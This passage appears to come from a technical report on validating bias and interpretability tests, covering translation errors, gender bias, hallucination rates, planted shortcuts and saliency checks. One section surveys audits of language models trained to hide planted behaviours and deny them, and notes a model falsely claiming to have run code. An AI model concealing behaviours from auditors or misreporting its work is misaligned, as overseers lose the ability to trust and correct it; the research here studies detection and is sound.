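A difference that passes all these tests may still come from something other than the languages. In *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) trained Transformers to translate between English and Chinese in both directions, using 1 million or 10 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. They selected test sentences that a model translated well (a sentence-level BLEU above 0.5), then deleted each character in turn, and then each word in turn. If BLEU fell below 0.1, they checked the translation by hand.

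Some translations failed completely. When "Maternal breastfeeding" lost its first letter, the Chinese translation was about raising money for UN peacekeeping. In other cases, the model left out part of the sentence or copied English letters instead of writing Chinese. The table counts these severe errors. The last column, calculated from those counts, excludes the copied English.

| Direction | Training pairs | Deleted unit | Deletions tested | Severe errors | Copied English | Error rate | Rate without copied English |
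|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1 million | Character | 14,722 | 18 | 10 | 0.122% | 0.054% |
| Chinese–English | 1 million | Character | 11,093 | 6 | 0 | 0.054% | 0.054% |
| English–Chinese | 10 million | Character | 30,079 | 33 | 33 | 0.110% | 0% |
| Chinese–English | 10 million | Character | 14,031 | 1 | 0 | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| English–Chinese | 1 million | Word | 2,521 | 8 | 3 | 0.317% | 0.198% |
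| Chinese–English | 1 million | Word | 6,666 | 8 | 0 | 0.120% | 0.120% |
| English–Chinese | 10 million | Word | 4,945 | 9 | 7 | 0.182% | 0.040% |
| Chinese–English | 10 million | Word | 8,461 | 10 | 0 | 0.118% | 0.118% |

English–Chinese has the higher error rate in all four comparisons, but this apparent bias came mostly from a convention in the training texts. Chinese texts sometimes leave foreign names in English, so the models had seen English in the Chinese half of their training data. Without the errors where the model copied English, English–Chinese has a higher error rate in one comparison, a lower one in two, and an equal one in the fourth. When Shi and colleagues removed the training sentences with English in the Chinese half and retrained the smaller English–Chinese model, it no longer copied English after character deletions.

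The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted per deleted character or per sentence, because English sentences had about 42 characters that could be deleted and Chinese sentences about 18. With 1 million training pairs, English–Chinese has about twice as many severe errors as Chinese–English per deleted character, but five times as many per sentence. The deletions are not equivalent either, since a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter.

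Each condition had only one model and few errors. Even if every deletion were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 18 to 6 in about 1 in 13 comparisons. Deletions from the same sentence are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The domain of the data can also confound a comparison. Papi and colleagues found lower correlations between attention and saliency for Italian than for English speech, but this could reflect differences in the recordings. The most direct check is to train models for both pairs on equal amounts of the same kind of text, such as translations of the same documents, and see whether the difference remains.

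### Subword splitting, word order and morphology

Shi and colleagues used character models because splitting words into pieces can itself cause translation errors. How often an edit changes the number of pieces depends on the language and on the text used to train the splitter. To control for this, a tester can compare only sentences in which the edit changes the number of pieces by the same amount, or check whether the difference between language pairs also appears in character models.

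German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so it is often further from its subject than a French verb would be. Sennrich's character model made more agreement errors when the distance was long. A model could therefore do worse on English–German than on English–French only because the distances are longer in the German test sentences. To rule this out, the tester should compare sentences with similar distances.

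Morphology also affects what counts as a correct answer. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined occupations that their models often got wrong on WinoMT. In Russian, the words they list for CEO, physician, lawyer and sheriff have no feminine form. When "she" refers to a physician, a model may therefore have no feminine noun to write, and the test counts the ordinary Russian word as an error. The test can also reward a wrong translation. A model that translates "mechanic" as *механика*, the science of mechanics, gets credit if the mechanic is a woman, because the noun is feminine.

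### The same data with different architectures

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared three designs for translating from English. The bilingual design has a separate model for each language pair. The shared design has one encoder and one decoder for all languages. The language-specific design has an encoder and a decoder for each language, all trained together. The researchers trained the shared and language-specific designs once with English, German, Spanish and French, and again with English–Russian data added. The table gives the percentage of WinoMT sentences translated with the correct gender.

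| | German | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 64.10 | 46.00 | 42.18 | 35.50 |
| Shared, without Russian | 53.86 | 51.67 | 45.55 | – |
| Shared, with Russian | 51.65 | 44.78 | 43.67 | 35.44 |
| Language-specific, without Russian | 56.28 | 54.19 | 45.81 | – |
| Language-specific, with Russian | 65.48 | 57.90 | 49.10 | 32.07 |

The languages rank in the same order in every row, which suggests that something about the language pairs affects the results. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the model. German leads Spanish by 18.1 points in the bilingual models and by only 2.1 in the language-specific model without Russian. Someone who tested only bilingual models would have greatly overestimated the difference between these pairs.

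Russian's last place is hard to interpret. The other pairs had about 2 million training sentences each from the European Parliament, while English–Russian had 1 million from a corpus compiled by the search company Yandex. Russian's lower accuracy could be due to the smaller dataset, the different domain, the missing feminine forms or the scoring.

The results for the other languages also changed when Russian was added. Accuracy for German rose by 9.2 points in the language-specific design and fell by 2.2 in the shared design. The paper attributes such differences to the architecture, but it reports only one score for each system, and retraining alone might account for much of these changes.

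Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for an explanation in the encoder and in the attention. First they trained a classifier to predict the correct gender from the encoder's vector for "the" or for the occupation. The classifier was about 30% more accurate for the bilingual English–German model than for the other bilingual models. This is the paper's best evidence for an effect of the target language, because the English test sentences were identical and German, Spanish and French had similar amounts of data from the same domain.

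To measure how concentrated the attention was, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the products. Contributions of 2, 2 and 2 from three source words give 0, while 4, 1 and 1 give 0.71. They did this for the target article ("the") in the first 100 WinoMT sentences.

In the first decoder layer, the shared model's attention was more concentrated than that of the other designs, except for Russian. Costa-jussà and colleagues concluded that wider attention helps a model find the pronoun. But in the second layer, the bilingual English–German model had the most concentrated attention for that pair and still chose the right gender in 64.1% of sentences. They explain that its vector for "the" already contains the gender, so concentrating on it helps. For Spanish and French,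 they attribute the bilingual models' lower accuracy to attention that is spread too widely. Because their explanation allows both wide and narrow attention to help or hurt, it needs to be tested by changing the attention, which the paper doesn't do.

### Errors by aligners, taggers and detectors

All three Russian systems score below 36% on WinoMT. A model that always wrote an identifiable masculine form would score about 47%, because that share of the sentences refers to a man. The Russian systems must also be giving many of the men the wrong gender, or the programs that find the occupation and determine its gender must often fail on Russian. Comparing language pairs therefore requires an estimate of how often those programs are wrong in each language.

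A study by ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, shows how to use such an estimate. A hallucination here is generated text that is false or that the source does not support. They trained a detector to mark hallucinated tokens in answers to questions, and corrected its count in each language:

estimated rate = (P × H)/(R × N)

H is the number of tokens the detector marks, and N is the number of tokens in all the answers. P is the detector's precision, the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it marks.

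Suppose the detector marks 10% of the tokens in each of two languages. If its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.6 in the first language, the estimated true rate is 15%. If those values are reversed in the second, the estimate is 6.7%. The uncorrected counts would hide this difference. The same correction works for a gender tagger if someone has checked a sample of its decisions in each language.

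### Hallucination rates in a hundred directions

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, measured how often translation models produce text unrelated to the source or repeat phrases that the source does not repeat. They translated about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences between English and each of 32 languages, in both directions, with three sizes of M2M-100 and with SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest. The table groups the 64 directions by how much training data exists for them and gives each group's mean rate as a percentage, with the median in brackets.

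| Model | Low-resource, 16 directions | Medium, 38 directions | High-resource, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 15.20 (2.86) | 0.254 (0.05) | 0.025 (0) |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 12.53 (1.42) | 0.110 (0) | 0.010 (0) |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 11.22 (2.19) | 0.034 (0) | 0 (0) |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.35 (0.57) | 0.055 (0.02) | 0.005 (0) |

The mean hallucination rates for low-resource directions are far above the medians, so a few directions account for most of the hallucinations. For the smallest M2M-100 model, the eight worst directions must average at least 27%, since the other eight are at or below the median. Calling 15% the typical rate for a low-resource pair would be misleading.

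Guerreiro and colleagues found more hallucinations in translation out of English than into it. For the smallest M2M-100 model, the rates were 6.2% and 1.8%. They also tested 25 language pairs without English, but warn against comparing the average for those pairs with the English results because the two sets contain different languages.

Most of the variation follows the amount of training data, but results from SMaLL100 suggest that training choices matter too. SMaLL100 was trained on the same number of sentences for every direction, whereas M2M-100 was trained on far more for the common ones. SMaLL100's mean rate for low-resource directions was about a fifth of its much larger teacher's. It also has a shallower decoder, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. But the rate changed this much while the languages stayed the same, so it cannot be a fixed property of the pairs.

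The detector may add to the difference. Guerreiro and colleagues set its threshold using high-resource directions, then discarded a suspected hallucination if either of two other models rated the translation a good match for the source. If those models are less accurate for low-resource languages, they will filter out fewer false alarms in those languages.

A second experiment tested sensitivity on better matched samples. For 31 target languages, Guerreiro and colleagues took English sentences that every model translated adequately and kept the 20% with the best average translations. They then misspelt words, changed capital letters or inserted a common word at the start. With equal samples and good starting translations, the mean hallucination rate was below 0.3% in every group of languages. The rate for the largest M2M-100 model was 0.296% for low-resource languages and 0.017% for medium-resource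 ones. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, at 0.059% and 0.183%, and most of its hallucinations disappeared when it translated the sentence again. These rates come from very few failures, so the ranking of individual languages is unreliable.

### Evidence from large language models

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that natural hallucinations in translation are so rare that researchers have to translate huge amounts of text to find enough of them. In the paper, training language models to prefer sound translations over hallucinated ones reduced hallucinations by 96% on average in the trained language pairs and by 89% in three target languages left out of training. Most of the problem was therefore shared across language pairs, although some pairs may have had more of it.

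*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that Dinka and Kanuri consistently had some of the lowest scores across models, and that hallucinations were common in their English translations. The paper describes this error analysis as preliminary.

Studies of question answering disagree on whether models hallucinate more in lower-resource languages. ul Islam and colleagues tested 11 models in 30 languages and found no correlation between the corrected hallucination rate and the amount of text available in a language. Sindhi, with only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, 5.8% of tokens, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.8%. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher rates for lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic. Up to 60% of answers from the smallest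 of their five models contained at least one hallucination.

The conflict is more likely to come from the detectors than from what each study counts, which is tokens in one and answers in the other. For 25 of the 30 languages, including Sindhi, ul Islam and colleagues estimated precision and recall only on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. They checked this shortcut against human labels in five high-resource languages. The corrected rates agreed well in those five, with a correlation of 0.83, but nobody has shown that they would for Sindhi. The difference in counting probably does not explain the conflict, because counting answers should make English look worse than Icelandic. Models in the 2025 study wrote longer answers in languages they knew well, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

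Translated test questions can create differences of their own. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found half-translated questions and wrong scientific terms in Icelandic tests. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, measured the effect of such faults on 165 tasks that require tools such as web search. In one machine-translated task, the answer "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, had become the Arabic word for a lion cub. Linguists corrected the tasks in five languages, and three leading models attempted both versions. These are GPT-5.4's scores:

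| | Machine-translated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1% | 47.3% |
| German | 47.3% | 63.6% |
| Hindi | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Korean | 33.3% | 62.4% |
| Portuguese | 47.3% | 58.2% |

Its score on the English original was 66.7%. Across the three models, correction raised scores by 10.9 to 32.7 points. It also changed the order of the languages, moving Korean from 14 points below Portuguese to 4 points above. That 4-point lead is a difference of seven tasks and could be due to chance.

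Kim and colleagues work for LILT, a translation company that benefits if machine translation needs human review. Their linguists also replaced American roads and units with local ones, so some tasks may have become easier as well as more accurate. But a wrong answer key lowers a score whatever the model does, and correcting tasks with this kind of fault changed whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer counted as right in 68% of cases. After correction, Arabic scores were still 19 points below English for GPT-5.4 and 30 points below for Claude Opus 4.6. The models may be weaker in Arabic, or the Arabic web may contain less of the information the tasks require.

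## Validating a test on models with a planted bias

When researchers plant a bias in a model, they choose the cue, so they can mark each test result as right or wrong. They usually cannot check a result that shows an apparent bias in an ordinary model.

A model may not learn a cue planted in its training data. If the model does not use the cue, a test that does not detect it is correct, so researchers first have to confirm that adding or removing the cue changes the output. This check is itself a minimal-pair test, which works because the researchers know what to edit. Models with a planted bias are therefore most useful for validating methods that have to identify the cue without prior information about it, such as saliency.

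### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of biased models that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unbiased models that it flags. Both are necessary, because a test that flags every model has a detection rate of 100%. Suppose a tester trains 40 models with a planted cue and 40 without it:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue planted | 34 | 6 | Detection rate: 34/40 = 85% |
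| No cue planted | 4 | 36 | False-alarm rate: 4/40 = 10% |

With so few models, the false-alarm rate is uncertain (95% interval about 3% to 24%). Of the 38 flagged models, 34 (89%) are biased, but that share is so high only because half of the models in this experiment are biased. If 50 of 1,000 models in ordinary use had such a bias, the test would flag about 42 of them and 95 of the other 950, so only about 31% of the flagged models would be biased.

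The same design could validate a test for language-pair bias. The tester would plant a cue in the German–English training data, leave the French–English data clean, and check that the test flags only German–English.

### "However" and informal French

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted a bias to check SOCRAT, their method for inferring dependence from a system's translations of altered sentences. French has an informal word for "you", *tu*, and a formal one, *vous*. They collected about 6,000 English–French examples with informal French and put "However" before each English sentence. They then added 1 million examples without "however" in the English and trained a translation model on the mixture. Only 0.6% of the examples contained "however", but all of those had informal French.

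The trained model translated "However, you might think this is good" with a sentence that began *Tu peux penser* ("You can think"). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran SOCRAT with 50 variants of the sentence and found that *tu* and *peux* depended strongly on "However", while a second *tu* later in the translation did not depend on "you". When they removed "However", the model switched to the formal register. Replacing "However" with "Therefore" would have been a useful control, to check that the model was responding to this word and not to any opening adverb.

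SOCRAT can therefore expose a planted link, but the experiment does not show how reliably. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give examples but no detection rate. They also report no comparison model without the bias, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A fair comparison model would be trained on data that contained "However" equally often, but with formal and informal French in their usual proportions, so that the two models differed only in the planted bias.

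Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did score SOCRAT in a simpler setting, a pronunciation dictionary that maps about 130,000 English words to speech sounds. To explain the entry for a word, SOCRAT compared it with entries for words at most two letter edits away. For 100 randomly chosen words, they labelled by hand which letters corresponded to which sounds. SOCRAT's alignment error rate was about ten points higher than that of an alignment program trained on the whole dictionary.

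Even these labels may differ from the true dependence. The "e" in "hate" changes the vowel sound from that in "hat", but an annotator might link the vowel only to "a". SOCRAT would then score lower for correctly finding the effect of "e".

Finally, they applied SOCRAT to Microsoft's commercial translation service, Azure, for which no ground truth was available. They used Azure to translate gender-neutral English sentences into French. The translations tended to use masculine forms for doctors and professors and for people described as smart or talented, but feminine forms for charming or compassionate dancers. SOCRAT linked "charming" to *danseuse* (a female dancer) and "doctor" to the masculine *ce* ("this").

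Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that grammar does not explain the strength of these links. This is plausible for "charming", but *médecin* ("doctor") is a masculine noun and *ce* has to agree with it, so the link from "doctor" may reflect grammatical agreement. A minimal pair could test the link from "charming". If replacing it with "talented" changed *danseuse* to *danseur*, the adjective would be affecting the noun's gender.

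### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

To score saliency methods, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three sets of English texts: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented two words that never occurred in the original texts, here called A and B, and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

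- **Single word.** A indicates one label and B the other.
- **Word in context.** A and B indicate the label only if another invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** A and B both appear, and whichever comes first indicates the label.

They copied random texts, inserted the words at random positions and set each label according to the shortcut. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the words into some original texts without changing the label. One word alone therefore didn't reliably predict the label, which encouraged the model to use both.

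Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts labelled according to the shortcut, the models' accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, a difference that only the shortcut could explain. On ordinary test texts, the models with planted shortcuts lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the problem.

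They measured each saliency method by its precision, the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. They counted the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives precision in per cent for an LSTM and BERT. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient for each word. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, much as SOCRAT fits a regression to altered sentences.

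| | Sentences, single word | Sentences, in context | Sentences, ordered pair | Full reviews, single word | Full reviews, in context | Full reviews, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| LSTM, gradient times embedding | 100 | 76 | 92 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 66 | 80 |
| BERT, gradient length | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
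| BERT, gradient times embedding | 29 | 58 | 31 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| BERT, LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 99 | 77 | 71 |

Gradient length, the best method for BERT, is the worst for the LSTM in most columns. Gradient times embedding gets a perfect score when validated on the LSTM with single-word shortcuts, but it misses most single-word shortcuts in BERT's film-review sentences and most context shortcuts in the LSTM's full reviews.

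A method that always found one word of a two-word shortcut and missed the other would have a precision of about 50%. The missed word can be far down the ranking. In the Wikipedia comments with the context shortcut, a tester using gradient length would have to read an average of 26 words down the LSTM's ranking to find both words, compared with 2 for BERT.

Small choices within a method also affect its precision. For BERT with single-word shortcuts in full reviews, integrated gradients had a precision of 99% with the mask token as the baseline, 59% with a vector of zeros, and 28% with the padding token.

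All these results come from one training run per model, so some of the differences between methods may disappear if the models are retrained. Precision also does not measure false alarms, because a saliency ranking always puts some word first, even when the model has learned no shortcut.

### When the user does not know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of image classifiers reveal a spurious cue and whether they raise false alarms. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They planted the cue by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

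To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they took images the model had not assigned to that class, added the cue and measured the share of predictions that switched to it. They called a model biased if this share was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The table shows their results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. The scores measure how similar two explanation maps look. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

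| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model's map of a tagged image, and the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models' maps of tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both models' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

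All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also, somewhat less strongly, when the model did not. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag and the most prone to false alarms. No method worked well on the blurred background, which is harder to see, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The last row represents a user who has never heard of the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem to this user. For guided backpropagation, the two models' maps are very similar. For the other methods, the maps differ, with a similarity below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. Maps from two normal models might differ just as much, so comparing such models would show whether the tag was responsible.

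*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models with and without a spurious cue, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But a user with only one model has no unbiased version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some were told about possible spurious cues. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept supplied by the user, such as stripes.

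| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Biased model, not told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered the median rating of the biased model from 4 to 3 among people who did not know about the cues. These people became more cautious, but only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the model. But someone who already suspects that the model relies on a hospital tag can add one to an image and see whether the prediction changes, which is a more direct test than any of these explanations.

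### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Auditors of language models often don't know the cue or the behaviour it triggers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 of these audits for each combination of model and tools, and counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

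| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automatically generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers after pushing the model's internal vectors towards honesty | 22.3% |

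Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations, with stronger training against confessing.

These detection rates have no matching false-alarm rates, because every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised. Models pushed towards honesty often caused false alarms by reporting faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

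A minimal pair could easily reveal the favouritism towards Anthropic. The auditor would submit the same draft twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as a researcher from another company. Most of the difficulty was in thinking to change the employer. With chat alone, the auditor rarely found the behaviour. When a tool had the model write messages as a user, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the model.

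Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases closer to those in this report. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias towards rheumatoid arthritis diagnoses for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. They verified each bias with paired question sets that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant characteristic. A model passed if it often chose the biased answer when the patient had the characteristic and seldom did otherwise.

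They audited 163 such models and graded each audit from 1 to 5. The auditor was best at recovering the race bias and worst at recovering the age bias. When it had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. The auditor may therefore do much worse on models whose written reasoning hides the bias.

Other methods compare the model with the version from before the bias was planted. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines a model that learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. The words whose scores differed most between the two versions included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of another belief. An auditor can make this comparison only if they have the earlier version.

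### Whether planted cues are easier to find

When the invented words in Bastings and colleagues' study form a shortcut, they always determine the label, and they never occur in ordinary text. Natural cues are usually weaker. *UNMASK* (2026) examines classifiers trained on MNLI, an inference dataset in which word overlap suggests that one sentence implies another. Overlap changed the models' predictions by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, whereas the planted cues in Adebayo and colleagues' biased models changed at least 85% of eligible predictions. A saliency map could also highlight the shared words without showing that overlap was the reason for the prediction.

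The training that plants a behaviour can also leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal vectors of 33 planted models with those of their originals on unrelated web text. The differences on just the first few words of each text often revealed the subject of the extra training. Compared with an auditor that could only chat with the models, one that also had this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

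Such traces mainly help methods that look inside the network, but an auditor can also expose a model with a planted bias just by questioning it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) warns that asking a model about its surprising beliefs can reveal facts planted through artificial documents. An auditor that succeeds this way may have detected the planting method and could fail on a bias the model learned from ordinary data.

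Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the effect of the planting method from the strength of the behaviour. They used up to seven training methods to plant the same behaviour, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Methods that examine the models' internals still varied greatly in how well they found the behaviour. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's original training data, and generally much harder to find when a new model had learned them by imitating a model that already had them.

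Planting a bias can also make it harder to find. *Pando* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with planted decision rules, and argues that methods that fail in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This argument depends on planted rules being easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues found that Pando's training had damaged some of the models' other abilities, and retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. One tool for reading internal vectors improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the damage caused some of the original failures.

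Researchers can also check a method against natural behaviours they have already identified. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it faster. An earlier search had found prompts that made a Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

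When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the model made false claims about running code 64% as strongly as after full training. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

Natural cases are few, and researchers may know about them because they were easy to find. Researchers can cover weaker biases by varying the strength of a planted cue. In the experiment with "However", they could train several models on data in which the word precedes informal French in 100%, 80% or 60% of its occurrences. For each model, they would use minimal pairs to measure how often the word changes the register, and record how often the test finds the link.

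Suppose the test finds 95% of cues that change the register in nine out of ten sentences, but only 30% of those that change it in one or two out of ten. If it then finds nothing in a commercial translation system, the system is unlikely to have a bias as strong as the planted one, but it could easily have one as weak as the word-overlap effect in MNLI.

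## Validating a test with controls, deletion and retraining

A tester who plants a bias in a model knows what the test should find, but only for that model. Other checks work on ordinary models, including translation models whose biases are unknown. These checks can show that some explanations of a prediction are wrong, but not which explanation is correct.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change after its weights are destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original map. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised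 more than 95% of them, then compared the saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from the plain gradient. But guided backpropagation, the method that later proved best at finding the planted hospital tag, produced the same maps however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A map can therefore outline a bird even when the network cannot recognise birds.

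For gradient times input, Adebayo and colleagues found that the ranking of pixels stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the products, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. Suppose three pixels have values of 10, 1 and 0, and randomisation changes their gradients from (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) to (−0.6, 0.2, −0.5). The products change from (5, −0.4, 0) to (−6, 0.2, 0). The pixels keep their order when ranked by absolute value, because the input values largely determine the size of the products, but the order reverses when the signs are included.

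Randomising a model affects saliency scores differently for text than for images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer, with ten trials per layer. The median cosine similarity between the integrated gradients before and after randomisation was close to zero, which means they were unrelated. A word's score is the sum of many positive and negative products, one for each number in its embedding, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the influence of the input largely cancels out. The image results are therefore a poor guide to saliency in translation. A tester should randomise the translation model itself, feed it the same sentence pair, and check whether *Katze* still scores highest for "cat".

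Passing the check is weak evidence, because random noise passes it too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the similarity measure that is often used for images. For two maps A and B, it includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps score 1, maps with a covariance of 0.4 score 0.40, and two maps of unrelated noise score 0.005. A noisy method therefore appears more sensitive to the weights than a smooth one.

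Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely while some trained layers remain. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In their own test, which covered parts of each image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods that beat it under randomisation. But their argument does not justify a map that stays the same when no trained layers are left.

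The result of a check also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified check in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, averaging over samples to reduce noise and avoiding the biased similarity measures.

### Deleting the highest-ranked words

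If a saliency ranking is right, removing the top words should lower the model's confidence more than removing the same number of random words. This is the idea behind the deletion scores for speech models described earlier. For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | all words) − p(ŷ | all but the top words)

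sufficiency = p(ŷ | all words) − p(ŷ | only the top words)

Suppose the model's original prediction, ŷ, has a probability of 0.90. This falls to 0.30 without the two top-ranked words, to 0.75 without two random words, and to 0.85 if only the two top-ranked words remain. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 for the ranking and 0.15 for random removal, so the ranking does better. Sufficiency is 0.05, and a low value is good for this measure.

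Beating one random deletion is a weak test. Hase and colleagues also compared established methods with a search that tries many random sets of words and keeps the best one. Given equal compute on six text datasets, only their own new search method consistently beat this random search. The new method had an advantage, however, because it searched directly for sets that score well on the measures used in the comparison.

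The main objection to deletion is that a text with gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained enough information for good predictions, so most of the original drop occurred because the first classifier had not been trained on such images.

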